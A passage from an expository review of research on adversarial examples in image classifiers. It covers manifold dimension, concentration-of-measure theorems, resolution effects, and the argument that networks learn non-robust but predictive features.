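Their argument depends on how a region's dimension relates to its distance from a given image. They derive this relation for a simple shape, an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions of pixel space and has no thickness in the rest. The ellipsoid's centre and the image are two random points in the cube. The difference between two random pixel values has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, so the expected squared distance from the image to the centre is D/6, or 512 for CIFAR-10.

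In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no thickness, it can't come any closer than its centre. These directions contribute exactly (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the image lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid reaches some of the way. Salvatore and colleagues treat it here as a sphere with radius R, the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii, which gives

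squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

Their example uses radii drawn at random between 6 and 30, so R is √372, or about 19.3. The table gives the formula's results for D = 3,072, and its last column is for a much smaller ellipsoid.

| Dimension d | First term | Second term | Squared distance | Squared distance if every radius is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 509 | 0 | 509 | 512 |
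| 250 | 470 | 0 | 470 | 511 |
| 3,060 | 2 | 11 | 13 | 507 |
| 3,072 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 507 |

Salvatore and colleagues give about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid, which agrees with the formula. For a full-dimensional one they give about 50, where the formula gives 11. The formula is too low by a factor of nearly five because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Many of the ellipsoid's radii are well below 19.3, and it falls short of the image in those directions. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself gives about 52, so their figure is right for the shape they describe.

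The last column matters more for the argument. When the radii are tiny, adding dimensions barely reduces the distance, because the second term grows as the first shrinks. High dimension brings a region close to other points only if the region is also long in those dimensions. Even the large ellipsoid is too far away for an attacker to reach. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7.1, four times the longest perturbation that fits within the usual budget of 8/255. Standard networks are far easier to fool than this, so something besides the number of dimensions must bring their class regions so close to other points.

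### What the samples keep from the static

The samples start as static, which varies equally in every direction. If the search reaches 90% confidence after a very small change, each sample is still almost identical to the static it started as, and a million such samples will have nearly the same participation ratio as static.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, provide a way to check. They show that the participation ratio comes out too low when there are few samples. For N images of pure noise with D pixel values each, their approximation becomes

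1/PR ≈ 1/N + 1/D.

With a million images this gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 and over 130,000, so the standard networks' regions have almost exactly the same scores as the starting static would have without any network. The eigenvalues for standard networks also cluster around 0.1, close to the static's variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, along every axis.

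The headline figures are therefore weak evidence about the shape of the regions. They mostly confirm that the search did not have to go far. A search that started from images of one uniform colour would not have this built-in spread, and it could give a very different number for the same network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a work on transformers, describes a related bias, in which noise spread evenly over all directions pulls the participation ratio towards the full number of dimensions.

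The same effect exaggerates the difference between people and networks, because the comparison is between noisy samples and clean photographs. A person still sees a cat in a grainy photograph, so the human counterpart of a perceptual manifold contains noisy pictures too. Suppose we add noise with as much total variance as the photographs. The sum of the eigenvalues doubles, so the numerator quadruples, while the denominator barely changes because the noise is spread so thinly. The ratio rises from 10 to about 40. There is still a real difference, since moderate noise can't raise the ratio to 3,060 and no person would confidently call pure static a cat.

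### Close to everything, with little volume

Salvatore and colleagues write that a region with 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions fills nearly all of image space. If "fills" refers to volume, this can't be true of every class. A network's probabilities add up to 1, so no image can be both a "cat" and a "truck" with 90% confidence. The ten perceptual manifolds of a CIFAR-10 network therefore don't overlap, so on average each takes up at most a tenth of image space. For ImageNet's thousand classes, the limit is a thousandth.

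The ellipsoid doesn't help estimate the volume either. Salvatore and colleagues estimated the volume of a standard network's region by treating the region as an ellipsoid, then chose the radii of their own ellipsoid to match that estimate. An ellipsoid with such radii has a volume of more than 10²⁵⁰, whereas the entire cube has a volume of 1.

A set can have a high participation ratio even if it has almost no volume and is far from most images. One example is the set of balls of radius 0.1 around a million random images. Its participation ratio is again about 3,063, but the balls fill almost none of the cube. The squared distance from a new random image to the nearest ball would typically be about 460, not much less than the 512 between two random images.

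Salvatore and colleagues have separate evidence of closeness, because they recorded how far each search travelled. The average squared distance from the starting static to the sample the search found approached zero for the networks with the highest participation ratios and reached about 600 for those with the lowest. These distances are upper limits, since a search may miss a closer point. Searches that started from photographs instead of static travelled slightly less far. The distance measurements are the strongest result in the paper, and they don't depend on any estimate of dimension.

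An older experiment came much closer to measuring volume. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever the network gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The network made errors on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those errors. A linear softmax classifier made errors on 59.8% of the images, and a radial basis function network made none. Goodfellow and colleagues again attribute the errors to linearity, because a linear score becomes more extreme as an input moves away from the training data.

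The digit regions together therefore cover almost all of this noise, but their shares are very unequal. The network labelled 45.3% of the misclassified noise images as 5s and none as 8s. A CIFAR-10 network misclassified 93.4% of 1,000 noise images. It labelled about half of those errors as frogs and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. With no cases in 1,000 images, each of these five regions probably contains less than about 0.3% of the noise.

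Then Goodfellow and colleagues took one gradient step from noise images towards a chosen class. The step succeeded every time for trucks, so the truck region was within one step of every noise image, even though it contained hardly any of them. The success rate was 24.7% for airplanes, the hardest class, and averaged 75.3% over all ten classes.

A maxout network trained to make no errors on Gaussian noise still gave confident wrong answers when a gradient step was added to the noise. Training had removed random noise from the class regions, but the regions were still close to it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that class regions are close to everything because they are so large.

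### One perturbation for a hundred images

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, tried to count the regions around an image. The method looks for a single perturbation that, when added to every image in a batch, gives each one its own preselected label. It uses gradient descent to minimise the average loss over the batch. Fort attacked a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet classes, using CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. For batches of up to about 160 images, 200 steps were enough to give every image its chosen label, though the perturbations were larger than the usual limit of 8/255. Images of random noise were as easy to attack as photographs.

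Fort's estimate assumes that N regions of high confidence surround each image and that a perturbation moves each image into a region of a random class. With C classes, the chance that all n images get the right label is 1/Cⁿ. For at least one perturbation to work, there must be about

N ≈ Cⁿ

regions. For 1,000 classes and 100 images that comes to 10³⁰⁰. Fort writes the result as 10 to a power of order 100 and concludes that no defence can work by adding all these neighbouring images to the training set.

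The linear picture explains multi-attacks with far fewer regions. Suppose each of 100 images has a flat boundary with its target class at distance a, and the 100 boundaries face in unrelated directions. Random directions in 150,528 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the 100 separate perturbations barely interfere when added together, and their sum crosses every boundary. The sum has length a√100, ten times that of a single perturbation, which fits with the large changes that Fort needed. Each image needs only one nearby region per class. Cⁿ is then the number of possible lists of labels for the batch, not the number of regions around any one image.

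The regions that Fort counts are also not necessarily separate. Fawzi and colleagues connected images of the same class by paths that stayed inside the class region. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) extends their test from paths to loops. For every loop sampled, a surface that stayed in the region could fill it, at least at the resolution of the test. Two places where the "truck" region comes near a photograph are therefore probably parts of the same connected region.

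Fort's other experiments are more informative about size. In one, Fort optimised a perturbation P so that the network would label an image of a bird "nematode" at every multiple from P to 60P. The label held beyond that range, until about 160P. In another, the multiples from P to 5P gave five different labels. A class region can thus be very long in one direction and short in another.

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) gives the most direct evidence that class regions reach towards photographs of other things. Its algorithm starts from one photograph and moves towards a photograph of another class. At each step, it removes the part of the movement that points along the gradient, so the network's confidence in the original label hardly changes. That confidence stays at almost 1.0 along the whole straight line from the first photograph to the end point, and this works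 for arbitrary target photographs. Leftover static can't explain the result, because the search starts from a photograph. The result supports the claim that a class region extends towards everything, but a set of thin spikes could also do that without filling most of input space.

### Why robust networks score lower

The trend across the 18 networks may not show that a high dimension causes fragility, because the participation ratio and the distance to the region come from the same searches. In a fragile network, a search stops almost at once, so the samples keep the even spread of the static they started from. In a robust network, a search has to travel far. If many searches add similar patterns on the way, the samples vary mostly along a few axes and the ratio falls. The trend would then arise because robustness lowers the measured dimension.

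Other work gives a reason to expect similar patterns. The gradients of robust networks tend to look like recognisable parts of objects. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) cites evidence that robust training produces such gradients and that training for them can increase robustness. A search that follows these gradients towards the horse class will draw something horse-like on each sample of static. This explains both the recognisable animals and the low participation ratios without assuming that dimension causes either.

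The fixed threshold also distorts the comparison. On test images they classify correctly, standard networks often assign the class a probability of 95% or more, while robust ones typically assign 60–70%. A threshold of 90% therefore includes many ordinary photographs for a standard network but only unusually clear-cut inputs for a robust one. Some of the drop in dimension may come from this difference in selection.

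An earlier study with two of the same researchers found the opposite trend. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random flat slices through pixel space and searched each one for an input that the network gave a chosen class with 50% probability. Two flat sets in D dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. So if slices need d* dimensions before the search reliably succeeds, the class region has an effective dimension of about D − d*. All ten CIFAR-10 class regions of a standard network had an effective dimension above 3,000. Across many networks, those that coped better with random noise and other common image corruptions had higher-dimensional regions. Wider networks and larger training sets also raised the dimension, while averaging the predictions of several networks lowered it.

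The two trends don't strictly contradict each other. Resistance to random corruption differs from resistance to attack, and the slices measure a region's apparent size from the starting image, which depends on the region's distance as well as its shape. But the relation between dimension and robustness depends on how one measures each.

It is also doubtful that robust networks see images as people do, despite the recognisable horses and dogs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time. Two networks that always disagree must average 50% between them, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems.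 In a fairer test, 17 other robust networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

None of the networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied was trained to lower the dimension of its class regions. A direct test of their theory would be to train a network this way, without adversarial examples, and measure whether its robust accuracy improves.

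## The argument from high-dimensional geometry

In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that holds even 1% of the probability lies within a short distance of nearly every point. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If this holds for natural images, every classifier that makes some mistakes has adversarial examples for most of its inputs, wherever those mistakes lie.

### Why 1% of a sphere is close to the rest

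Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, worked this out for points spread evenly over a sphere. If a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong and its errors form one round cap, a random point is on average 79° from the cap in three dimensions, but only 6° away in 500 dimensions.

A random point's height above the equator very nearly follows a bell curve, as a random perturbation's movement towards a flat boundary does. Here the standard deviation of the height is 1/√500, or 0.045. The top 1% of a bell curve begins 2.33 standard deviations above the middle, so the cap extends down to a height of 2.33/√500, or 0.10. The average distance from a random point on the sphere to the cap is also about 0.10. By comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

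A cap is the most favourable shape the errors can have. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, no other set with the same share of the surface leaves the remaining points farther away on average, so errors scattered in small pockets would be even closer. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the mean distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top μ of a bell curve. This limit rises very slowly as classifiers improve. To double it from 0.10 to 0.21, the error rate must fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

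### Networks trained on two spheres

Gilmer and colleagues then trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point is on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3, so any concentric sphere with a radius in between separates the classes perfectly. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones, which puts its error rate below about 1 in 10 million.

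The attack used projected gradient descent and moved the point back onto its sphere after every step, so its true class could not change. It still found errors, at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. At an error rate of 1 in 10 million, the formula allows a mean distance of up to 0.23, so the network's errors were somewhat closer than they had to be. In one flat slice, spanned by two perpendicular adversarial directions, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice crossed the outer sphere. Although the errors extended a long way in some directions, none of 20 million random points had landed on one.

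A simpler network shows how this can happen. It computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

where the z's are a point's coordinates along 500 perpendicular axes, and assigns the point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It is right everywhere only if every α lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 values were outside this range, but the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. A random point has a little of every coordinate, so the values that are too high and those that are too low average out. An attacker can instead move the point towards the axes with bad values.

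With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples, so high dimension doesn't cause them unless the network makes some errors. But when Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect solution, errors appeared within 1,000 steps, because training reduces the average loss and can do so while the worst-case loss rises.

They also trained 60 networks with three designs and various amounts of data. In every design, the distance to the nearest error was close to the largest possible for the error rate. The nearest error would have been much closer if the errors were scattered in small pockets, so this is further evidence that a network's errors form a few broad regions.

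### Theorems for other kinds of data

The same reasoning works for any distribution in which sets expand quickly. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the general version, which Mahloujifar had proved earlier with other colleagues. Suppose we enlarge a set of probability at least α by adding every point within ε of it. Let h(α, ε) be the smallest probability the enlarged set can have. Then, for any classifier with error rate α, a random input lies within ε of a misclassified input with probability at least h(α, ε).

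This is true of all data, but it is alarming only if h is close to 1 when ε is small. Normal Lévy families, in which concentration becomes exponentially stronger as dimension grows, meet this condition. Any classifier with a noticeable error rate on such data is vulnerable to changes that are small compared with the inputs.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a theorem for the pixel cube. They describe each class c by its probability density and write U_c for the density's highest value. A class that spreads evenly over the whole cube has U_c = 1, and squeezing the class into a smaller part of the cube raises U_c. Suppose the classifier gives the label c to no more than half of the cube. Then, for a random image of class c, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong or that a change of L2 length at most ε gives it another label is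 at least

1 − U_c · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected.)

With U_c = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of length 1 can mean shifting each pixel value by less than 5 of its 256 levels, while two random points of the cube are about 22.6 apart. The guarantee weakens very quickly if the class takes up less space. If its images fill a smaller cube in which each pixel value covers only half its range, U_c is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula gives no positive lower bound until ε reaches 26. That guarantee is useless, because two random images of this class are only 11.3 apart. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because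 the limits depend on the attacker, the norm and a distribution that nobody knows exactly.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that images come from a generative model that turns d random numbers from a normal distribution into an image. The model must be smooth, meaning that the image changes by at most L for each unit of change in the numbers. If no label covers more than half of the images, a change of length 2L is enough to give more than 80% of them a different label. A typical image has a length of about √d on the same scale, so the change is relatively small when d is large and L is not.

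They fitted such a model to CIFAR-10 with d = 100. Their theorem then implies that, for any classifier, at least a quarter of the pictures change label after a perturbation no longer than 10% of the picture's own length. The corresponding figure was 0.02% for a standard network, which is 500 times lower than the theoretical limit, and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, which is 50 times lower. Some of this gap may come from a cautious estimate of the model's smoothness, but this kind of geometry still allows for much more robust classifiers.

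When Fawzi and colleagues allowed only changes that lead to another picture the generative model can produce, the standard network withstood changes about 30 times as large as when any change was allowed. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a similar contrast on a controlled visual task. Keeping the altered images on the data manifold removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and the rest tended to lie near the true boundary between the classes, as ordinary mistakes do. On the concentric spheres, by contrast, the attack found errors while staying on the data manifold. Image networks seem to have many more errors just off the manifold than on it, and their error rate on ordinary images does not include the errors off it.

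### Errors in noise

Nobody knows the probability distribution of photographs, but Ford and colleagues found a way to apply an exact theorem to real networks. They added Gaussian noise to a photograph, and the noisy copies follow a distribution whose concentration is known. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within

σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

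of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For a linear classifier, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is the same, and a flat boundary keeps errors as far from the noisy copies as any boundary can.

Five networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet all came close to this limit. Adversarial training moved errors farther from the noisy copies mainly by making the network better at classifying noisy images. High accuracy on new noisy images is hard to achieve. A CIFAR-10 network trained on images with added noise (σ = 0.15) correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of new ones.

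When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to an ImageNet picture of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From this error rate, the flat-boundary model predicts an error at a distance of 0.25 from the clean picture. An attack aimed at the same label found one at 0.19, fairly close to that prediction. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

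The theorem also covers only the noisy copies, not the clean photograph. A classifier could be right everywhere within a distance of 5 of the photograph and wrong everywhere beyond. It would misclassify nearly all noisy copies at σ = 0.1, because they are about 5.54 away, yet the photograph would have no adversarial example within 5. For clean photographs, the connection between errors in noise and adversarial examples has been observed in trained networks but does not follow from the theorem. An adversarially trained MNIST network is an exception, because it resists small perturbations better than an ordinary network but does no better in noise.

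### Why photographs may escape the theorems

The classes in CIFAR-10 give a reason to doubt that natural images are as concentrated as the theorems require. A tenth of the pictures show trucks. If every set with a tenth of the probability were within an imperceptible distance of nearly every image, then an imperceptible change could turn nearly any picture of a cat into a genuine picture of a truck, and people would be unable to tell the two apart.

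Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned this objection into a theorem. People recognise objects well despite small changes, so a fairly robust classifier of natural images exists. Pal and colleagues proved that one can exist only if the data are localised. For at least one class, nearly all of the probability must lie in a set whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions and ε is the perturbation that the classifier withstands. (They call such data "concentrated", which invites confusion with concentration of measure, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localised".)

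Their proof considers the images of a class that have no adversarial example within ε. These images must lie at least ε from the boundary of the class's decision region, and in many dimensions very little of a region's volume is that far from its boundary. For example, in 3,072 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 1% leaves only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume.

Dube (2018), in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite from the same property of balls. If nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface, a tiny change should be enough to move a random image in it into another class. This follows if images are spread evenly through the region, but if they gather deep inside, the volume near the surface contains no images for an attacker to start from.

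Pal and colleagues showed that localisation makes robustness possible if the small sets that the classes occupy are also about 2ε apart. Without this separation, two classes could occupy the same set. In their example on a high-dimensional sphere, one class surrounds a point P, with distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class has infinite density at P, so Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the sphere doesn't guarantee adversarial examples. A flat boundary that cuts off the region around P separates the classes, and a perturbation of length 0.01 can move only about a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second across it.

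People may have adversarial examples that nobody has found, since attacks on networks use gradients and nobody can compute the gradient of a brain. But the objection based on human vision doesn't depend on people having none. Researchers already assume that a perturbation within the budget leaves the true class unchanged, and on that assumption the true labelling is itself a robust classifier. Shafahi and colleagues count any change of label as adversarial, even if the true class changes too, so their theorem also applies to the true labelling. If natural classes had a low U_c, nearly every image would have a genuine member of another class within a length of about 1, which contradicts that assumption about the true class.

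The theorems therefore do not show that adversarial examples of natural images are inevitable. Pal and colleagues prove only that a robust classifier exists when the classes are localised and separate. They give no general way to find one, so training may still produce a fragile classifier.

### Measuring the limit in real data

To estimate how much robustness real data allow, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a set that contains 1% of MNIST digits but lies as far as possible from the rest. They chose a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most. Its mean distance from the digits was 6.59, so a 1% error rate does not force errors to be closer than that on average. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the mean distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues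 had a higher error rate, 1.4%, but a mean distance of about 5.0. Robustness on MNIST can evidently improve a lot without any fall in the error rate.

Mahloujifar and colleagues extended this approach to worst-case perturbations. Their method searches a family of simple sets for the one that grows least when they add every point within ε. For the L-infinity norm, each set is everything outside a collection of boxes. They proved that the estimate converges to the true limit on robustness as the samples increase and the family becomes richer. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the limit in most settings allowed far more robustness than the best networks of the time had achieved, so they concluded that concentration of measure cannot be the only cause of vulnerability. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) refined the estimates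 by searching among half-spaces. These searches find a set of errors that grows little, but nobody knows whether training can produce a classifier with just those errors.

### Higher resolution and smaller perturbations

Increasing the number of pixels does not by itself tighten the limit on a classifier's robustness, although people often blame it because networks for large photographs are easier to fool than networks for small digits. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. They proved that the limit on any classifier's robustness, measured in L2 distance, then grows by a factor of b. The L2 length of the images grows by the same factor, so the limit per pixel stays the same.

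Ordinary networks nevertheless became much more fragile on the enlarged digits, while adversarially trained ones behaved as the theory predicted, so the extra fragility came from training. CIFAR-10 networks were also much easier to fool than networks for 56 × 56 digits, although both kinds of image have about 3,100 dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class.

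In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues published a larger study with real photographs. They first checked whether image classes are localised by enclosing each class in a box aligned with the directions in which its images vary. For VegSeed, a collection of photographs of vegetable seeds, the average side of the box was 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 × 96, on a scale where the whole pixel cube has sides of 1. (This is the geometric mean, which determines the volume.)

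These estimates are rough because the researchers had only 300 photographs per class, which they expanded to about 30,000 by rotating, cropping and filtering. That is barely more than the 27,648 dimensions at the higher resolution, and having so few samples makes a box look narrower than it is. But even with sides of 0.45, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee unless a perturbation changes a typical pixel value by at least half its full range, while the attacks in the study needed changes of less than 3%.

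The researchers then trained 192 networks, one for each combination of three image collections, four resolutions, four architectures and four training methods (ordinary training and three defences). For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure for the most robust network at the lowest and the highest resolution, converted into a typical change on the 0 to 255 scale and a total L2 length.

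| Images | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | Total length, 64 × 64 | Total length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed (vegetable seeds) | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 (dishes) | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB (AI-generated pictures) | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

At higher resolution, the mean squared change needed for an untargeted attack fell by a factor of about 6 for Food-30 and more than 20 for ResynthDB. Forcing a particular wrong label also became easier, though it took two to four times as much mean squared change on average. The inevitability theorems do not explain this increase in fragility.

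However, the total length of the perturbations increased. A 400 × 400 picture has 39 times as many pixel values as a 64 × 64 one, so an attacker can spread a somewhat longer perturbation much more thinly. The networks' robustness did not grow in proportion to the size of the picture, the way it could have on the enlarged digits.

The geometry doesn't prevent a network for large pictures from being as hard to fool as one for small pictures. For example, a classifier for 256 × 256 pictures could average each block of 4 × 4 pixels and pass the result to a network for 64 × 64 pictures. Fooling this classifier would take at least as large a mean squared change per pixel value as fooling the small network. The classifier would lose only the accuracy that depends on fine detail, and the networks in the study were typically more accurate at higher resolutions.

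The number of inputs to the network does not explain the trend either. One of the four architectures, based on CLIP, resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels, but the mean squared change needed to fool its undefended version on VegSeed still fell tenfold between the lowest and the highest resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from geometry, from the data or from the networks. The effect was strongest for ResynthDB, where the task is to identify which of ten image generators made a picture, and they suggest that extra pixels may do the most harm when a classifier must rely on weak cues.

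## The argument that networks learn predictive features people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain faint patterns that reliably predict the class, although people don't notice them. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favour ears and tails over these patterns. An attacker can then reverse a pattern with a change too small to see. If this explanation is right, a network that labels an altered photograph of a cat "truck" is responding to real evidence for "truck" that people ignore.

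### Features that predict well and break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. They shift and scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Their definitions are for two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and E stands for the average over all images.

- A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above 0. It then tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.
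- A useful feature is robust if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above 0, where the minimum is over every change δ that the attacker may make. It still tends to indicate the right class after the worst of these changes.
- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push that second average below 0, so that the feature tends to indicate the wrong class.

For example, suppose a network has to tell cats from trucks in pictures with 3,072 pixel values. Take a fixed pattern that assigns a plus or minus sign to each value, with equal numbers of each. In pictures of cats, values with a plus are on average 0.01 higher and values with a minus are 0.01 lower. In pictures of trucks, the shifts are reversed. A shift of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 256 levels in an image file, and it is hidden by other differences between pictures, which have a standard deviation of 0.25 per value. But if the network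 flips the sign of the values marked minus and averages all 3,072, the signal remains 0.01 while the standard deviation of the other differences falls to 0.25/√3072, or 0.0045, which is less than half the signal.

The pictures also contain a large patch whose brightness is typically 0.3 above the midpoint for cats and 0.3 below it for trucks, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The attacker may change each value by up to 8/255, or 0.031.

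| | Faint pattern | Bright or dark patch |
|---|---|---|
| Average of y·f, no attack | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Average of y·f, under attack | −1.95 | 0.75 |
| Pictures classified correctly, no attack | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| Pictures classified correctly, under attack | 0.0001% | 91.0% |

The faint pattern is more accurate than the patch on ordinary pictures but less accurate under attack. If the two features vary independently, the combination that is most accurate on ordinary pictures classifies 99.6% of them correctly, but only about 0.1% under attack. The patch gives little protection because this combination puts most of the weight on the pattern.

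The attack on the pattern adds up thousands of tiny changes, as Goodfellow and colleagues described. Ilyas and colleagues add that networks come to depend on such faint signals because using them reduces mistakes.

### A training set with only robust features

Nobody can list the features in real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to select them. For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they picked another training image at random and changed it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the network's last layer before the class scores. They then gave the changed image the label of x. The features that the network uses should now match this label. Any other feature should keep its value from the randomly picked image, and that value is unrelated to the label.

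They then trained a new network on the filtered images without adversarial examples. As a control, they repeated the procedure using a standard network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on the original test images, with budgets measured in the L2 norm.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
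| Ordinary, images filtered by a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images made an ordinarily trained network partly robust, so a standard architecture or training method does not lead to extreme fragility with every dataset. The control used images filtered by a standard network. These still looked like their starting images, so most seemed mislabelled, but a new network trained on them classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly.

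The robustness is much weaker than that of the network used as the filter, and later tests suggested an even larger gap. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used the stronger AutoAttack and measured robustness of 18.93% at an L2 budget of 0.5. They concluded that robust features in the data are not enough to make a network robust. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found only 2.0% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

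Crawford and colleagues then used the new network as a filter. The resulting images looked like their starting images, as they do with a standard filter, so the network was apparently using non-robust features again. Their explanation is that a network can compute the same robust information from fragile features, and a training set cannot determine which features it uses.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

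The second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues isolates the non-robust features. They assigned each training image a target class and used projected gradient descent to alter the image until a standard network classified it as the target. They limited the change to an L2 norm of 0.5, typically 2.3 levels per pixel value. Then they replaced the true label with the target class. The target was random in one version and the next class on the list in the other, so that every bird was labeled "cat" and every cat "deer". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

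| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine groups of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result for the next-class version is especially surprising because a network that learned from what a person sees in those images would answer "cat" for every bird and get almost nothing right. The new network gave such shifted answers for only 16.2% of the test images. It had learned to recognise cats from pictures of birds that shared nothing with real cats except what the attack had added.

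Ilyas and colleagues also made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, whose features an attacker can hardly change within this budget. A network trained on the perturbed images gave the correct label for 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. It had learned from the visible content, as one would expect when the perturbations contain little to learn from.

Accounts that treat adversarial examples as accidents do not easily explain this experiment's result. If a network classifies an altered image of a bird as a cat only because the boundary of the cat region happens to pass close by, through overfitting or high-dimensional geometry, the alteration need not have anything to do with cats. In that case, we would not expect a new network to learn about cats from it.

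### The Gaussian model

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a case simple enough for exact results. The data form two Gaussian clouds, centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The inverse matrix gives a large weight to directions in which the data vary little, because even a small shift in those directions is informative. But the attacker's budget is an L2 length, which weights all directions equally. Ilyas and colleagues proved that the attacker's advantage comes from this mismatch. For a fixed total variance, the attacker can increase the loss least when the data vary equally in every direction.

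Two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Let μ be (1, 0.1), with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. The weights are then 1 and 40, and the classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but the centre of each cloud is only 0.12 from the boundary. Training against an attacker leaves μ unchanged and replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the weights become 0.84 and 0.85. The distance to the boundary rises to 0.77, while accuracy falls to 86.4%, because the classifier now makes little use of a feature that predicts the class well.

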